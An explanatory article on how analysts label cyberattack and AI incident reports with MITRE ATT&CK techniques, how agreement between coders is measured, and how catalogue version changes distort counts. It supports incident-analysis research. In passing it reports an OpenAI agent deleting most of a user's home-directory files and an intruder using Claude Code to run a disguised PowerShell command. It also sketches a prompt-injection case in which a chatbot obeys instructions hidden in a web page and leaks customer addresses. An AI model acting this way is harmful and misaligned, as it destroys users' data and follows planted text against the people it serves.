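# Coding AI Incident Reports by Technique: What Disagreement over MITRE ATT&CK Labels Shows

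## What is technique coding, and how is agreement between coders measured?

Technique coding means reading a free-text account of a cyberattack and labelling it with methods from a fixed list of attacker methods. Companies, governments and security firms write these accounts after an intrusion, each in its own words, and the labels make the accounts comparable. The best-known list is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation. The people who assign the labels are called coders, or annotators, and two coders often label the same report differently. Researchers who collect reports of harm from AI systems face the same task, but their cases are harder to code because many have no attacker.

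### The structure of ATT&CK

MITRE began the catalogue in 2013 for an internal research project on spotting intruders already inside a network, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Some staff played attackers and others defenders, and both needed common names for what intruders do. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) dates the first public release to May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The current version, the twentieth, came out on October 13, 2026. Its main part, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Smaller parts cover mobile devices and industrial control systems.

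A tactic is the attacker's goal at one step of an attack. Execution, for instance, is the goal of running the attacker's own code on a victim's machine. A technique is a way to achieve that goal. One technique for Execution is Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), in which the attacker issues commands through a program that accepts them. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique. For example, T1059.001 is the use of PowerShell, a command-line tool that comes with Windows.

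A procedure is what a particular attacker did in a particular case. MITRE's PowerShell entry, *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2020), lists a great many procedures. One comes from the 2016 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, when a group known as Sandworm Team used PowerShell scripts to run a password-stealing tool in memory. Incident reports describe procedures, which have no technique numbers of their own, so the coder has to assign each one the number of the technique it belongs to.

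One procedure can need several technique labels, so the levels do not nest as neatly as the numbering suggests. Strom and colleagues describe a group called APT28 using PowerShell to inject code into a Windows process that holds login credentials, then copying the credentials from its memory. This one procedure needs three labels: PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory (where the credentials are held). A coder who records only PowerShell has chosen a correct label but missed the other two.

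A technique can serve more than one tactic. For example, an attacker may schedule a task on a machine to keep access after a restart or to gain higher privileges. Each sub-technique has exactly one parent technique, and some techniques have no sub-techniques. MITRE added sub-techniques in 2020 because some techniques had become very broad while others covered a single narrow behaviour, as Strom and colleagues explain in the revised edition of their paper.

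### AI incident databases

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system contributed to harm or, under some definitions, to near harm. Such databases are modeled on transport safety records. The AI Incident Database's *About* page compares the need for one to the need for the records that American authorities keep on aviation and on fatal road crashes. Researchers mostly use three of these databases.

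The AI Incident Database (AIID), a non-profit project, gives each event a number and files press reports under it. The numbers had reached at least 1836 by November 2026. Incident 1836, listed on the database's *Large language model developers* page, concerns the disruption of a classified network at the US National Security Agency. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incident numbers between the start of May and the end of July.

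The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). Software scans the news, groups articles about the same event and writes the labels. AIM held about 19,533 entries at the start of December 2026. That figure is hard to compare with AIID's because it includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so. For example, one entry from December 1 is a warning by Denmark's central bank about cyber risks.

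The third is the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) report that it contains over 2,000 incidents. They pooled 9,705 entries from all three databases to study how organisations respond when AI fails, the kind of work that common labels make possible.

### What a label can record

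The October 2026 version of ATT&CK includes a breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruder had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, launch a disguised PowerShell command on five of the servers that control logins. An AI system did some of the work, but there was an attacker with a goal, and MITRE files the behaviour under T1059.001, the technique for PowerShell, as it would for any other attack that used it.

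In the other event, AI Incident Database entry 1671, an OpenAI agent reportedly deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory. If an intruder had deleted them, a coder could have used an ATT&CK technique for destroying data. But ATT&CK tactics describe an adversary's goals, and this event had no adversary. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) make the same point about unethical uses of AI in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*. They regard such uses as fundamentally different from security incidents because nobody is attacking.

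For the deleted files, a coder can still record the failure cause (the technical reason the system misbehaved) and the harm category (here, loss of property). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction among existing schemes. Some classify incidents by cause, such as distributional bias (roughly, training data that do not match the people or situations the system encounters in use). Others classify them by the damage done, such as financial loss or harm to physical health.

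A single event can be labeled with a technique, a failure cause and a harm. Suppose someone hides instructions in a web page, a company's chatbot reads the page and obeys them, and customers' addresses leak out. Hiding the instructions is the technique, the chatbot's inability to tell instructions from ordinary text is the failure cause, and the loss of privacy is the harm. Two coders could easily agree on the harm, which is usually what the news story is about, but disagree on the cause, which may be visible only in logs that no journalist has seen. High agreement on harm categories is therefore weak evidence that coders would agree on causes or techniques.

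### Why consistent labels matter

The most obvious use of coded incidents is counting them. MIT publishes trends based on labels that a language-model pipeline assigned to incidents in AIID, and it found that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Such a rise can come from more fraud or from looser use of the fraud label. Using one pipeline for every incident makes the second explanation less likely, though the pipeline can also repeat the same misreading across the whole database.

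Comparisons between reporters are less reliable because different people do the labelling. If one company files a leak under manipulated input and another files a near-identical leak under poor access control, their yearly totals will differ for reasons unrelated to safety. Security analysts already know this problem. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues compared the ATT&CK labels that commercial detection products give their alerts and found that an analyst could reach different conclusions about the same threat depending on which product was running.

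People also use labels to find earlier cases that resemble a new one, and a search will miss a case with the wrong label. Labels affect spending too. Strom and colleagues describe organisations that list the techniques a known group uses, check which of them their own tools can detect, and spend on the gaps. A mislabelled technique can hide one of these gaps. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge the products they had already installed.

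### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which independent coders give the same report the same labels. High reliability does not guarantee high validity, which is whether the labels are right, because coders can agree on the wrong labels.

The Windows program ipconfig.exe displays a computer's network settings. Attackers run it to find out where they are in a network, a technique ATT&CK calls System Network Configuration Discovery. But Strom and colleagues note that ordinary staff also run it routinely to fix connections. If two coders applied the technique wherever a report mentioned ipconfig.exe, they would agree perfectly on a passage about the victim's own technicians using it during cleanup, but both would be wrong.

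Poor reliability limits validity when a question has one right answer, since two coders who differ cannot both be right. It is less clear that ATT&CK questions always have one right answer. Virkud and colleagues describe the labels of different vendors as "equally-valid but inconsistent", which would mean that part of the fault lies in the catalogue rather than the coders. A researcher can measure reliability with only two coders and some reports, but measuring validity requires an answer key, which somebody also has to code.

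### The measures, on one example

Suppose two coders, A and B, each read the same 1,000 sentences from intrusion reports and decide, for every sentence, whether it describes an attacker using T1059, the scripting technique. The numbers are invented, but the technique is realistically rare enough, since most sentences in a report are about something else.

| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
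| **A marks it** | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| **A does not** | 6 | 980 | 986 |
| **Total** | 14 | 986 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of sentences on which the coders made the same choice, which here is (8 + 980) / 1,000, or 98.8%. If B had marked nothing, B would still have agreed with A on the 986 sentences that A left blank, and raw agreement would have been 98.6%. When a label is rare, nearly all the agreement comes from sentences that neither coder had any reason to mark, so raw agreement is high however the coders label the rest.

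**Cohen's kappa**, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two coders would reach by chance if each kept to their own rate of marking:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder marks 14 sentences in 1,000, a rate of 0.014. By chance, both would mark the same sentence with probability 0.014 × 0.014 = 0.000196, and both would leave it blank with probability 0.986 × 0.986 = 0.972196. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.9724. Kappa is then (0.9880 − 0.9724) / (1 − 0.9724) = 0.0156 / 0.0276, or about 0.57, compared with exactly zero for the sleeper. Chance alone would produce 97.2% agreement, and the coders' actual agreement closes a little over half of the gap between that and 100%.

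Researchers often interpret kappa using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". The cut-offs are a convention, and kappa depends heavily on how common the label is, so kappas for a rare technique and a common one are not really comparable. If the same 12 sentences were disputed but the technique were common, with 494 sentences marked by both coders and 494 by neither, raw agreement would still be 98.8%, but kappa would rise to about 0.98.

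**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The coders differ on 12 of the 1,000 sentences, so the observed disagreement is 0.012. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two judgements drawn at random from all 2,000 differ. Since 28 are "yes" and 1,972 are "no", this is (2 × 28 × 1,972) / (2,000 × 1,999), or about 0.0276. Alpha is 1 − 0.012 / 0.0276, again about 0.57.

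With two coders and complete data, alpha adds little to kappa. But alpha also works with several coders and with missing labels, for instance when five people share the reports and nobody reads them all. It can also treat some disagreements as smaller than others, so that confusing two sub-techniques of T1059 lowers alpha less than confusing two unrelated techniques.

**The Jaccard index** ignores sentences that neither coder marked. It is the number of sentences both coders marked divided by the number that at least one marked: 8 / (8 + 6 + 6) = 0.40. If each coder instead lists the techniques in a report, the index is the number of techniques on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index doesn't correct for chance, but this matters little for a label this rare, because two coders marking at random at these rates would both mark the same sentence only about 0.2 times in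 1,000.

**F1** comes from machine learning, where researchers use it to score a program against an answer key. If A's marks are the key, B's precision is the share of B's marks that are in the key (8 of 14), and B's recall is the share of the key that B found (also 8 of 14). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.57. It can also be calculated by counting the shared marks twice: (2 × 8) / (2 × 8 + 6 + 6) = 16 / 28. F1 stays the same if the coders are swapped, so it can measure reliability between two people, as well as validity when the key is trustworthy.

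Jaccard and F1 contain the same information, since F1 = 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index. A study that reports an F1 of 0.57 and one that reports a Jaccard index of 0.40 may have found the same level of agreement. F1 and kappa match in this example because kappa approaches F1 as the number of sentences that both coders leave blank grows.

### What else moves the score

Measured agreement depends heavily on the unit being coded. Suppose the 1,000 sentences came from 20 reports of 50 sentences each, and the coders are compared on whether they found the technique anywhere in each report. If both found it in 6 reports, each alone found it in one more, and neither found it in the other 12, the Jaccard index is now 6 / 8 = 0.75 and kappa is about 0.78. The scores change even though the coders' judgements do not, because the coders may have marked different sentences in the same report,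 which counts as agreement at the report level.

AI incidents add another level above the report, because one incident can have many reports. AIID's entry 1375, on OpenAI's handling of a suspect's chats before a school shooting in British Columbia, has 45. If two coders each read a different few of them, they are working from different evidence, and a low agreement score may reflect what they read as much as how they applied the labels.

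The number of possible labels also affects agreement. A yes-or-no question about T1059 is far easier than a free choice among the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in the main part of ATT&CK. If one coder writes T1059 and the other T1059.001, they disagree on the exact identifier but agree on the technique and the tactic, so a study can report three different scores for the same pair of answers. Researchers must also decide how to combine results across techniques. Pooling all the judgements lets common techniques dominate the result, while averaging the scores for each technique gives a technique that appeared twice the same weight as one that appeared two hundred times.

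Scores for rare labels are also unstable. If A and B had each also marked one of the sentences that only the other had marked, they would share 10 marks and differ on 10. Changing those two sentences in a thousand would raise the Jaccard index from 0.40 to 0.50 and kappa from 0.57 to 0.66.

Finally, agreement scores depend on whether the coders worked alone. If A and B discuss their 12 disputed sentences and settle every one, a step researchers call adjudication, every measure rises to 1. The final labels may well be better, but the perfect score doesn't show how a third coder would label the same sentences. Letting B see A's labels before choosing causes a milder version of this problem. Most companies and regulators that file reports to a shared database will never meet to discuss their differences, so the relevant score for them is the one measured before any discussion.

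## How does a report become a list of ATT&CK identifiers, and what happens when the identifiers change?

Security analysts call this kind of coding "mapping". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a guide to it, *Best Practices for MITRE ATT&CK Mapping*, which it wrote with a federal research institute that MITRE runs. MITRE teaches much the same method in its own training. The coder finds a piece of attacker behaviour in the text, researches it, chooses the tactic, then the technique, then the sub-technique, and compares the result with another analyst's. CISA lets coders who know the catalogue well start from the technique instead.

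CISA also offers Decider, a free program that guides the coder through the same choices with questions about what the attacker did. According to CISA's *Helping Cyber Defenders “Decide” to Use MITRE ATT&CK*, Decider worked with versions 11 and 12 of ATT&CK at its launch, and CISA had just revised the guide to include changes up to version 12. The catalogue is now at version 20. A coder who follows every step correctly with an old copy can still produce identifiers that MITRE has since withdrawn.

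### Coding a short report

The following report is invented.

> An employee in accounts opened a spreadsheet attached to an email disguised as an invoice from a regular supplier. A script then ran and downloaded a second program from the internet. The intruder stopped the antivirus service on the employee's computer, copied payroll files from it to an online storage account, and cleared the Windows event logs before leaving.

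The coder first looks for things the attacker did. Real reports often also include long lists of file fingerprints and server addresses. These help defenders search for the same intruder, but they get no technique label because they are not behaviour. The invented report contains eight behaviours if we count the employee opening the spreadsheet. The attacker depended on that act, and ATT&CK covers it under the technique User Execution.

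The next step is research. If the paragraph summarises a longer technical analysis, the coder should read that analysis, and should look up any unfamiliar tool or command. Two coders can already diverge at this step, because one may find an appendix that the other never opens. Here we assume that the paragraph is the only source available.

To choose a tactic, the coder asks what the attacker wanted at that moment. The attacker sent the email to get into the network (Initial Access) and copied the payroll files to steal them (Exfiltration). Stopping the antivirus service fits Defense Impairment, which MITRE defines as trying to break security tools so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening. Once the tactic is settled, the coder has to read only the techniques listed under it. The result looks like this:

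| Words in the report | Tactic | Label in version 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "attached to an email" | Initial Access | Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001) |
| "posed as an invoice from a regular supplier" | Stealth | Impersonation (T1684.001) |
| "opened a spreadsheet" | Execution | Malicious File (T1204.002) |
| "A script then ran" | Execution | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) |
| "downloaded a second program" | Command and Control | Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) |
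| "stopped the antivirus service" | Defense Impairment | Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) |
| "copied payroll files from it to an online storage account" | Exfiltration | Exfiltration to Cloud Storage (T1567.002) |
| "cleared the Windows event logs" | Defense Impairment | Clear Windows Event Logs (T1685.005) |

The script is coded only as a parent technique, T1059, because the author doesn't name the scripting language. It may have been Visual Basic, which spreadsheets can contain, or PowerShell, which attackers often use, and each has its own sub-technique. CISA's rule is to stop at the parent only when the text lacks the detail to choose a sub-technique, as it does here.

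T1685 is also a parent technique, but in that row no detail is missing. Its sub-techniques cover logs and faked status screens, while MITRE's description of the parent includes stopping services. A reader who sees only the list of identifiers can't tell that the coder chose T1059 for lack of information and T1685 because no sub-technique fit.

Starting from the tactic can also cause a coder to miss a technique. Most people would file a fake invoice under Initial Access, find the phishing technique there, and stop. They would miss Impersonation, which is listed under Stealth. *Techniques*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group within MITRE, reproduces the description of Impersonation in full. It covers attackers who pose as a known sender, such as an outside supplier, so it fits the invented email well. The neighbouring sub-technique, Email Spoofing, requires the attacker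 to have altered the email's header, and the invented report contains no evidence of that.

The last row is even harder, because someone who clears event logs may be hiding or may be breaking a defence. MITRE describes the purpose of Clear Windows Event Logs as hiding the activity of an intrusion, but lists the technique under Defense Impairment. It lists a similar act, deleting the history of typed commands, under Stealth, as part of a technique called Indicator Removal. A coder who reasons from the attacker's goal could easily choose Indicator Removal for the event logs too.

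The final step, comparing with another analyst, is a form of adjudication and is meant to catch errors of this kind.

CISA's guide also lists common mistakes. One is to jump to a conclusion on thin evidence, such as assigning T1059.005 (Visual Basic) because the attachment was a spreadsheet. Another is to miss a label that the text supports less obviously, such as the one for the employee opening the file. A third is to confuse similar techniques. A coder might choose Transfer Data to Cloud Account (T1537) for the payroll files because of its name, but that technique covers moving data between two accounts on the same cloud service, and these files came from an employee's computer.

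Those mistakes affect label counts differently. Writing T1059.005 instead of T1059 leaves the technique and the tactic correct. Leaving out User Execution removes a behaviour from the record, and readers of the finished list cannot tell that it is missing.

### How MITRE changes the catalogue

To be listed in ATT&CK, a technique needs evidence that real attackers have used it. Strom and colleagues describe the catalogue as based on real-world observations, and most of the evidence is published reporting, which MITRE cites at the foot of each entry. Version 19 added an entry on hiding malicious code in invisible Unicode characters. It cites seven publications, all from 2025, including one about a worm that spread this way. The entry appeared in April 2026, more than a year after the earliest of the seven, so analysts who coded those reports when they came out had to use a broader label or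 none.

MITRE decides what goes into ATT&CK. In February 2026 it set up a council with members from Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike, CISA and others to advise on content, method and quality standards, but the council has no governing authority over the catalogue (MITRE, 2026). Having a single editor helps reliability because each technique has only one official definition at a time.

MITRE has released a new version of ATT&CK every April and October since late 2020. According to MITRE's *Version History*, these regular releases raise the first part of the catalogue's two-part version number, and smaller releases, mostly to correct typos and data, raise the second. The latest version is 20.1, a small correction to version 20.

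The catalogue keeps growing. According to MITRE, its main part, called Enterprise, had 191 techniques and 386 sub-techniques in version 11 (April 2022), for a total of 577 labels. Version 20 has 706, which is 22% more. That release made little work for people maintaining old labels. It added techniques, including some about attackers' use of AI, but MITRE lists no withdrawn techniques in Enterprise.

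Each technique also has a version number of its own, separate from the catalogue's. MITRE introduced these in October 2018 and started every entry at 1.0. The release notes then sort changes into kinds, which matter differently to someone holding a file of old labels:

| Change | What MITRE does | What happens to an old label |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Fixes a typing error, a link or metadata and leaves the entry's version number alone | It stands |
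| Minor change | Moves the entry from, say, 1.0 to 1.1 | It usually stands |
| Major change | Moves the entry from, say, 1.0 to 2.0 | The identifier survives, but the definition needs rereading |
| Revocation | Withdraws the entry and names another that replaces it | It needs the new identifier |
| Deprecation | Withdraws the entry without a replacement | It has no successor |

MITRE's notes define "minor" and "major" only by the version numbers, so a coder needs the change log to see whether an entry's meaning has changed. Between versions 18 and 19, the entry for the ipconfig program went from 1.1 to 1.2. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Software* lists only three altered values, none of which requires a coder to revisit a label: the date of modification, the entry's version number and the version of the data format.

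Revocations are common and mostly easy to handle. In 2022 MITRE merged a sub-technique for scheduling tasks on Linux (T1053.001) into a more general one (T1053.002), so coders could replace the old identifier with the new one. In the same release MITRE replaced T1547.011, which covered changes to a type of settings file on Apple computers, with a standalone technique, T1647, which is now listed under Defense Impairment. A coder updating a label from 2021 may therefore have to trace several changes.

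Deprecation is rarer and removes a technique without replacing it. According to the *Website Changelog*, MITRE reduces a deprecated technique's page to a warning and hides it from search to discourage people from using it. MITRE can also reverse a deprecation. Version 20 restored a technique for mobile devices, Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, that had been missing since version 11. Somebody who coded phone attacks throughout that period would find the technique in the early years and the latest one but not in between, whether or not attackers had been using it.

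### The end of Defense Evasion

MITRE rarely changes tactics, but in version 19, released on April 28, 2026, it split one of the largest, Defense Evasion (TA0005), into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The old definition, which CISA's *Credential Access (TA0006)* reproduces, was broad and covered disabling security software as well as disguising data and scripts.

D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), a post by a company that sells security automation, points out a practical reason for the split, which is that the two behaviours call for different responses. Defenders have to pick out an intruder who blends in from a mass of normal activity. If the intruder has switched off the monitoring, they must contain the intruder at once and then check which of their tools still work.

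MITRE reused the identifier TA0005 for Stealth and gave Defense Impairment a new one, TA0112. MITRE's current definition of TA0005 covers hiding "without modifying security controls or compromising collection and monitoring feeds", which excludes behaviour that the old definition named as an example. This is a problem for anyone who counts labels, because the same identifier now has a narrower meaning.

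Suppose a company applied 200 labels under TA0005 in the six months before the change. Of these, 130 were for hiding, 60 were for damaging defences, and 10 were for behaviour that MITRE has since moved to other tactics such as Execution. If attackers do exactly the same things in the next six months, the company's TA0005 count will fall by 35% to 130, and a manager could reasonably conclude that intruders have become less evasive.

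Adding TA0112 to the later figure brings the total to 190, which is still 5% too low because of the 10 labels that went elsewhere. The total can also be too high. D3 Security notes that MITRE placed some techniques under both new tactics, so a program that counts a behaviour once for each tactic would count those twice. The only safe way to compare the figures is to go back to the techniques and assign all of them to tactics by one version's rules.

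MITRE withdrew the technique Impair Defenses (T1562) and merged it, together with two of its sub-techniques, into the new technique Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). It gave the other sub-techniques new numbers under Defense Impairment. This is a bigger change than the one to TA0005, but it is less likely to mislead. Somebody will ask why a chart that counts T1562 drops to zero after the update, whereas counts of TA0005 still look believable.

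The reorganisation also affects measured agreement, even when coders' judgements stay the same. In version 18, restarting Windows in safe mode to keep security software from loading and disabling the software directly were both sub-techniques of T1562. Two coders who disagreed about which of these a report described still agreed on the technique. In version 19, Safe Mode Boot is a separate technique (T1688), so the same coders agree only on the tactic, and their score is lower if a study measures agreement by technique.

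### Remapping old labels

To help users update old labels, MITRE publishes two change logs with each release, one for people to read and one for software. For the Defense Evasion split, it also provides a crosswalk, a table showing where each old identifier now belongs. According to D3 Security, the table has a row for each technique and a column for the type of change, such as "Merged into new technique" or "Became new sub-technique". Most techniques kept their numbers and changed only their tactic.

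How well a crosswalk works depends on how the identifiers changed. When one old identifier has one successor, a program can make the replacement. For instance, the old sub-technique for tampering with a firewall (T1562.004) became the technique T1686. A program can update merged identifiers just as easily, replacing T1562, T1562.001 and T1562.006 with T1685. But the merger can't be reversed afterwards, because T1685 alone doesn't show which of the three the coder originally chose.

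Labels are hardest to update when MITRE splits a technique. Before version 19, T1211 covered any exploitation of a software flaw to evade defences. MITRE kept that number for exploits that hide activity and created T1687 for exploits that damage defences. An old T1211 label can't be converted with a lookup table, because it doesn't show which kind of exploit the report described. Someone has to reread the report and decide, and two people may decide differently. The update can therefore create disagreement over a report that everyone had coded the same way.

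Makers of security software have had to give their customers instructions for handling these changes. Elastic, for example, sells a product that searches a company's logs with stored queries called detection rules. Each rule has ATT&CK labels, which its alerts inherit. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that the company updates the labels on its own rules automatically, while customers must fix the rules they wrote themselves. The software flags those with outdated identifiers. Customers first replace the T1562 family, then decide whether the behaviour targeted by each rule still under Defense Evasion involves avoiding detection or disabling a control.

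Changing a rule doesn't relabel old alerts, because each alert stores its own copy of the labels from the day it was raised. A search for TA0005 in Elastic's product can return old Defense Evasion alerts mixed with new Stealth alerts. Elastic suggests searching for TA0005 and TA0112 together when alerts from before and after the change both matter. This covers the two tactics that MITRE split Defense Evasion into, but not the techniques it moved elsewhere.

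Elastic's rule editor offers only version 19 of ATT&CK. The maker of a tool often decides which version a coder uses, and different makers update on different days. MITRE's Navigator, a program for marking techniques on a chart of the whole catalogue, warns users who open a chart saved under another version. According to MITRE's *Releases*, the warning includes a link to the change log if the main version number differs, and disappears after six seconds if the difference is smaller.

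Training material goes out of date as well. In August 2020 MITRE added a note to its course for threat analysts telling students to use version 6 of ATT&CK rather than version 7, which had come out the month before. Version 7 had introduced sub-techniques, so presumably answers based on it would not have matched the course's.

### Version mismatch and disagreement of judgement

Two coders can assign different labels because they read a report differently or because they used different versions of the catalogue. The invented report shows how to tell these causes apart. Coder A uses version 20 and assigns the eight labels in the table above. Coder B uses version 18 and reads the report the same way, except that B assumes the script was Visual Basic.

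Three of B's labels differ from A's only because of the ATT&CK version. B labels the impersonated supplier T1656, the old number for the same technique, and likewise labels the antivirus service T1562.001 and the event logs T1070.001. A and B disagree only about the script, which A labels T1059 and B labels T1059.005. The other four labels are identical.

As written, the lists share 4 of 12 distinct labels, a Jaccard index of 0.33. Translating B's list into version 20 raises the overlap to 7 of 9 labels, an index of 0.78. The difference in versions caused most of the apparent disagreement, and the rest comes from the argument about the script.

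This works only if each label comes with a record of the ATT&CK version used. Sometimes the version can be inferred from the identifier, since T1685 can't come from version 18 and T1562 can't come from version 19. But the identifier T1059 hasn't changed for years, and TA0005 appears in both versions with different meanings. Once the version is known, the definition the coder used is easy to find, because MITRE keeps permanent copies of the old pages. A study of agreement can avoid the problem by giving all its coders the same version, but people who combine labels from many organisations, collected over several years, can't do that.

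Translation also can't supply labels that didn't exist when the report was coded. Suppose an intruder asked a public chatbot to work out who runs a company's payroll department. Version 19 added a technique for this, Query Public AI Services (T1682). A coder using version 18 might have chosen the technique for searching open websites, or might have left the behaviour out. A crosswalk has no row for T1682, because the technique replaced nothing. If the coder left the behaviour out, there is no label to translate, and someone has to read the report again.

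## How closely do trained annotators agree when they code the same threat report?

Two coders who use the same version of ATT&CK can still label the same report differently, and few researchers have measured how often they do. *What Are Adversaries Doing?* (Tamanna, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 studies of software that extracts attacker behaviour from text and similar records. Most of the datasets behind these studies rely on hand-assigned labels, but only four of the studies address agreement between annotators. For most of the others, nobody knows how far a second annotator would have agreed with the labels.

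### Four measurements

One of those four studies, *AnnoCTR* (Lange, Müller and colleagues, 2024), includes 120 reports from five security companies with ATT&CK labels. A graduate student of media informatics, who had interned with a cybersecurity group and helped design the labelling rules, assigned all of these labels. A security professional with five years' experience then coded nine of the reports (416 sentences). The researchers compared the two coders' lists of techniques for each report and found an average F1 of 54%. If each coder had listed 13 techniques for a report, that score would mean about 7 techniques appeared on both lists.

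The professional had no time for extended training. Lange and colleagues therefore think 54% understates what trained coders could achieve, and they acknowledge that the exercise was not a proper agreement study.

In *CTI-HAL* (Della Penna, Natella and colleagues, 2025), two annotators coded 69 reports on seven hacking groups. (The paper gives a total of 81, which appears to count 12 reports twice.) They divided most of the reports between them, but both coded the 12 reports on the group APT29. Each annotator highlighted passages in the PDF and attached a technique to each passage. Two people seldom highlight exactly the same words, so software paired highlights with similar text and discarded those without a close match. Krippendorff's alpha for the paired highlights averaged 0.70 across three ways of measuring text similarity.

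*Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) uses 83 detailed accounts of intrusions from the website The DFIR Report. The researchers used only the case summary where there was one, and split the text into 2,076 sentences. Two of them each labelled about half of the reports, choosing from the 211 techniques in ATT&CK version 17.1 and ignoring sub-techniques.

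To check agreement, both annotators labelled a random sample of 195 sentences, about a tenth of the total. They then relabelled 981 sentences where agreement had been low, checked a tenth of those, and settled the remaining conflicts in a meeting. Their final mean Cohen's kappa was 0.68 over 114 techniques, of which 65 (57%) reached 0.7.

In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, Das, Banik and colleagues (2026) converted 150 reports into STIX, a standard format that lets programs exchange information about threats. They labelled attacker behaviour with techniques and sub-techniques from version 19.1 of ATT&CK. Two cybersecurity researchers then judged whether each of the 147 labels in 25 of the reports was supported, partially supported or unsupported. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.67. This measure treats a disagreement between "supported"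 and "unsupported" as bigger than one between neighbouring verdicts.

Each row of the table compares two people.

| Study | Material both people coded | What the score compares | Labels | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues | 9 reports | List of techniques for each report | Techniques and sub-techniques | F1 | 54% |
| Della Penna and colleagues | 12 reports | Passages that both annotators marked | Techniques, with sub-techniques in a separate field | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 |
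| Ryan and colleagues | Samples of 195 and 98 sentences | Each technique in each sentence, after relabelling | Techniques only | Cohen's kappa, averaged over techniques | 0.68 |
| Das and colleagues | 147 labels in 25 reports | Verdicts on labels already assigned | Techniques and sub-techniques | Weighted kappa | 0.67 |

### Why the scores can't be ranked

Three of the four results fall between 0.67 and 0.70, but they measure such different things that the similarity means little. The raters who worked for Das and colleagues had the easiest job, because somebody else had already picked out the behaviours and chosen the labels. They gave the same verdict on 132 of the 147 labels, or 90%. However, each rated 119 labels as fully supported, so they would have agreed on about two thirds of the labels by chance. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, which is why it is 0.67.

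Accepting a label is also a weaker form of agreement than choosing it independently. A rater who would have labelled a script T1059 might well accept T1059.001 if someone else had already chosen it. The raters also judged only the labels they were shown, so a behaviour that the original coder had missed couldn't lower the score.

The two raters were fairly consistent with each other, as measured by kappa, but nearly a quarter of the original labels they checked needed correction. Both raters fully accepted 113 of the 147 labels (77%). After discussing their verdicts, they changed 25 labels and dropped 9. That total of 34 matches the number of labels that at least one rater had not fully accepted.

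Ryan and colleagues calculated their score after a round of relabelling and give no earlier figure. They relabelled nearly half of their dataset because agreement was low, so the two annotators probably agreed a good deal less at the start. Such a round can raise agreement sharply. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers a different security task, pairs of experts scored material about web attacks, and their weighted kappas rose from between 0.22 and 0.41 to between 0.93 and 0.97 after a calibration step. The study also used technique labels, but its researchers collected no independent agreement figures for them.

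The F1 from Lange and colleagues looks like the worst of the four results, but it comes from two people who had not settled their differences beforehand. The score would probably have been even lower if the comparison had been made sentence by sentence instead of between lists for whole reports.

F1 also has no correction for chance. The version of ATT&CK in that study had nearly 600 techniques and sub-techniques, but attackers use a few of them repeatedly, which makes chance agreement more likely than if they used all of them equally often. In the DFIR Report summaries, ten techniques account for about half of all labels. A coder who listed phishing and command scripts for every intrusion would be right fairly often without reading the reports, so a correction for chance would lower the 54% somewhat.

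Annotators agree more easily when they don't have to code sub-techniques, especially for the most common label, Command and Scripting Interpreter. This technique makes up 11.3% of the labels that Ryan and colleagues assigned, and their annotators never had to choose between its sub-techniques, such as PowerShell and Visual Basic.

### Missed passages and different labels

The passages that Della Penna and colleagues discarded before calculating alpha matter a great deal. Their example is a report on a phishing campaign suspected to be the work of APT29. One annotator, L, made 22 annotations, and the other, S, made 19. Under the first of the three ways of pairing highlights, they had 11 passages in common and chose the same technique for 8 of them.

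There were therefore 22 + 19 − 11 = 30 distinct annotations:

| | Annotations |
|---|---|
| Both marked the passage and chose the same technique | 8 |
| Both marked the passage but chose different techniques | 3 |
| Only L marked the passage | 11 |
| Only S marked the passage | 8 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The alpha for this report is 0.67, which Della Penna and colleagues class as substantial agreement. The observed disagreement is 3 in 11, or 0.27, which implies an expected disagreement of about 0.83. The calculation excludes the 19 passages that only one person marked.

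If we count those passages, the annotators agreed on 8 of 30, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.27 and an F1 of (2 × 8) / (22 + 19), or 0.39. The alpha of 0.67 comes from the same two annotators and the same report, but it measures only how well they agreed on the technique for passages that both had labeled.

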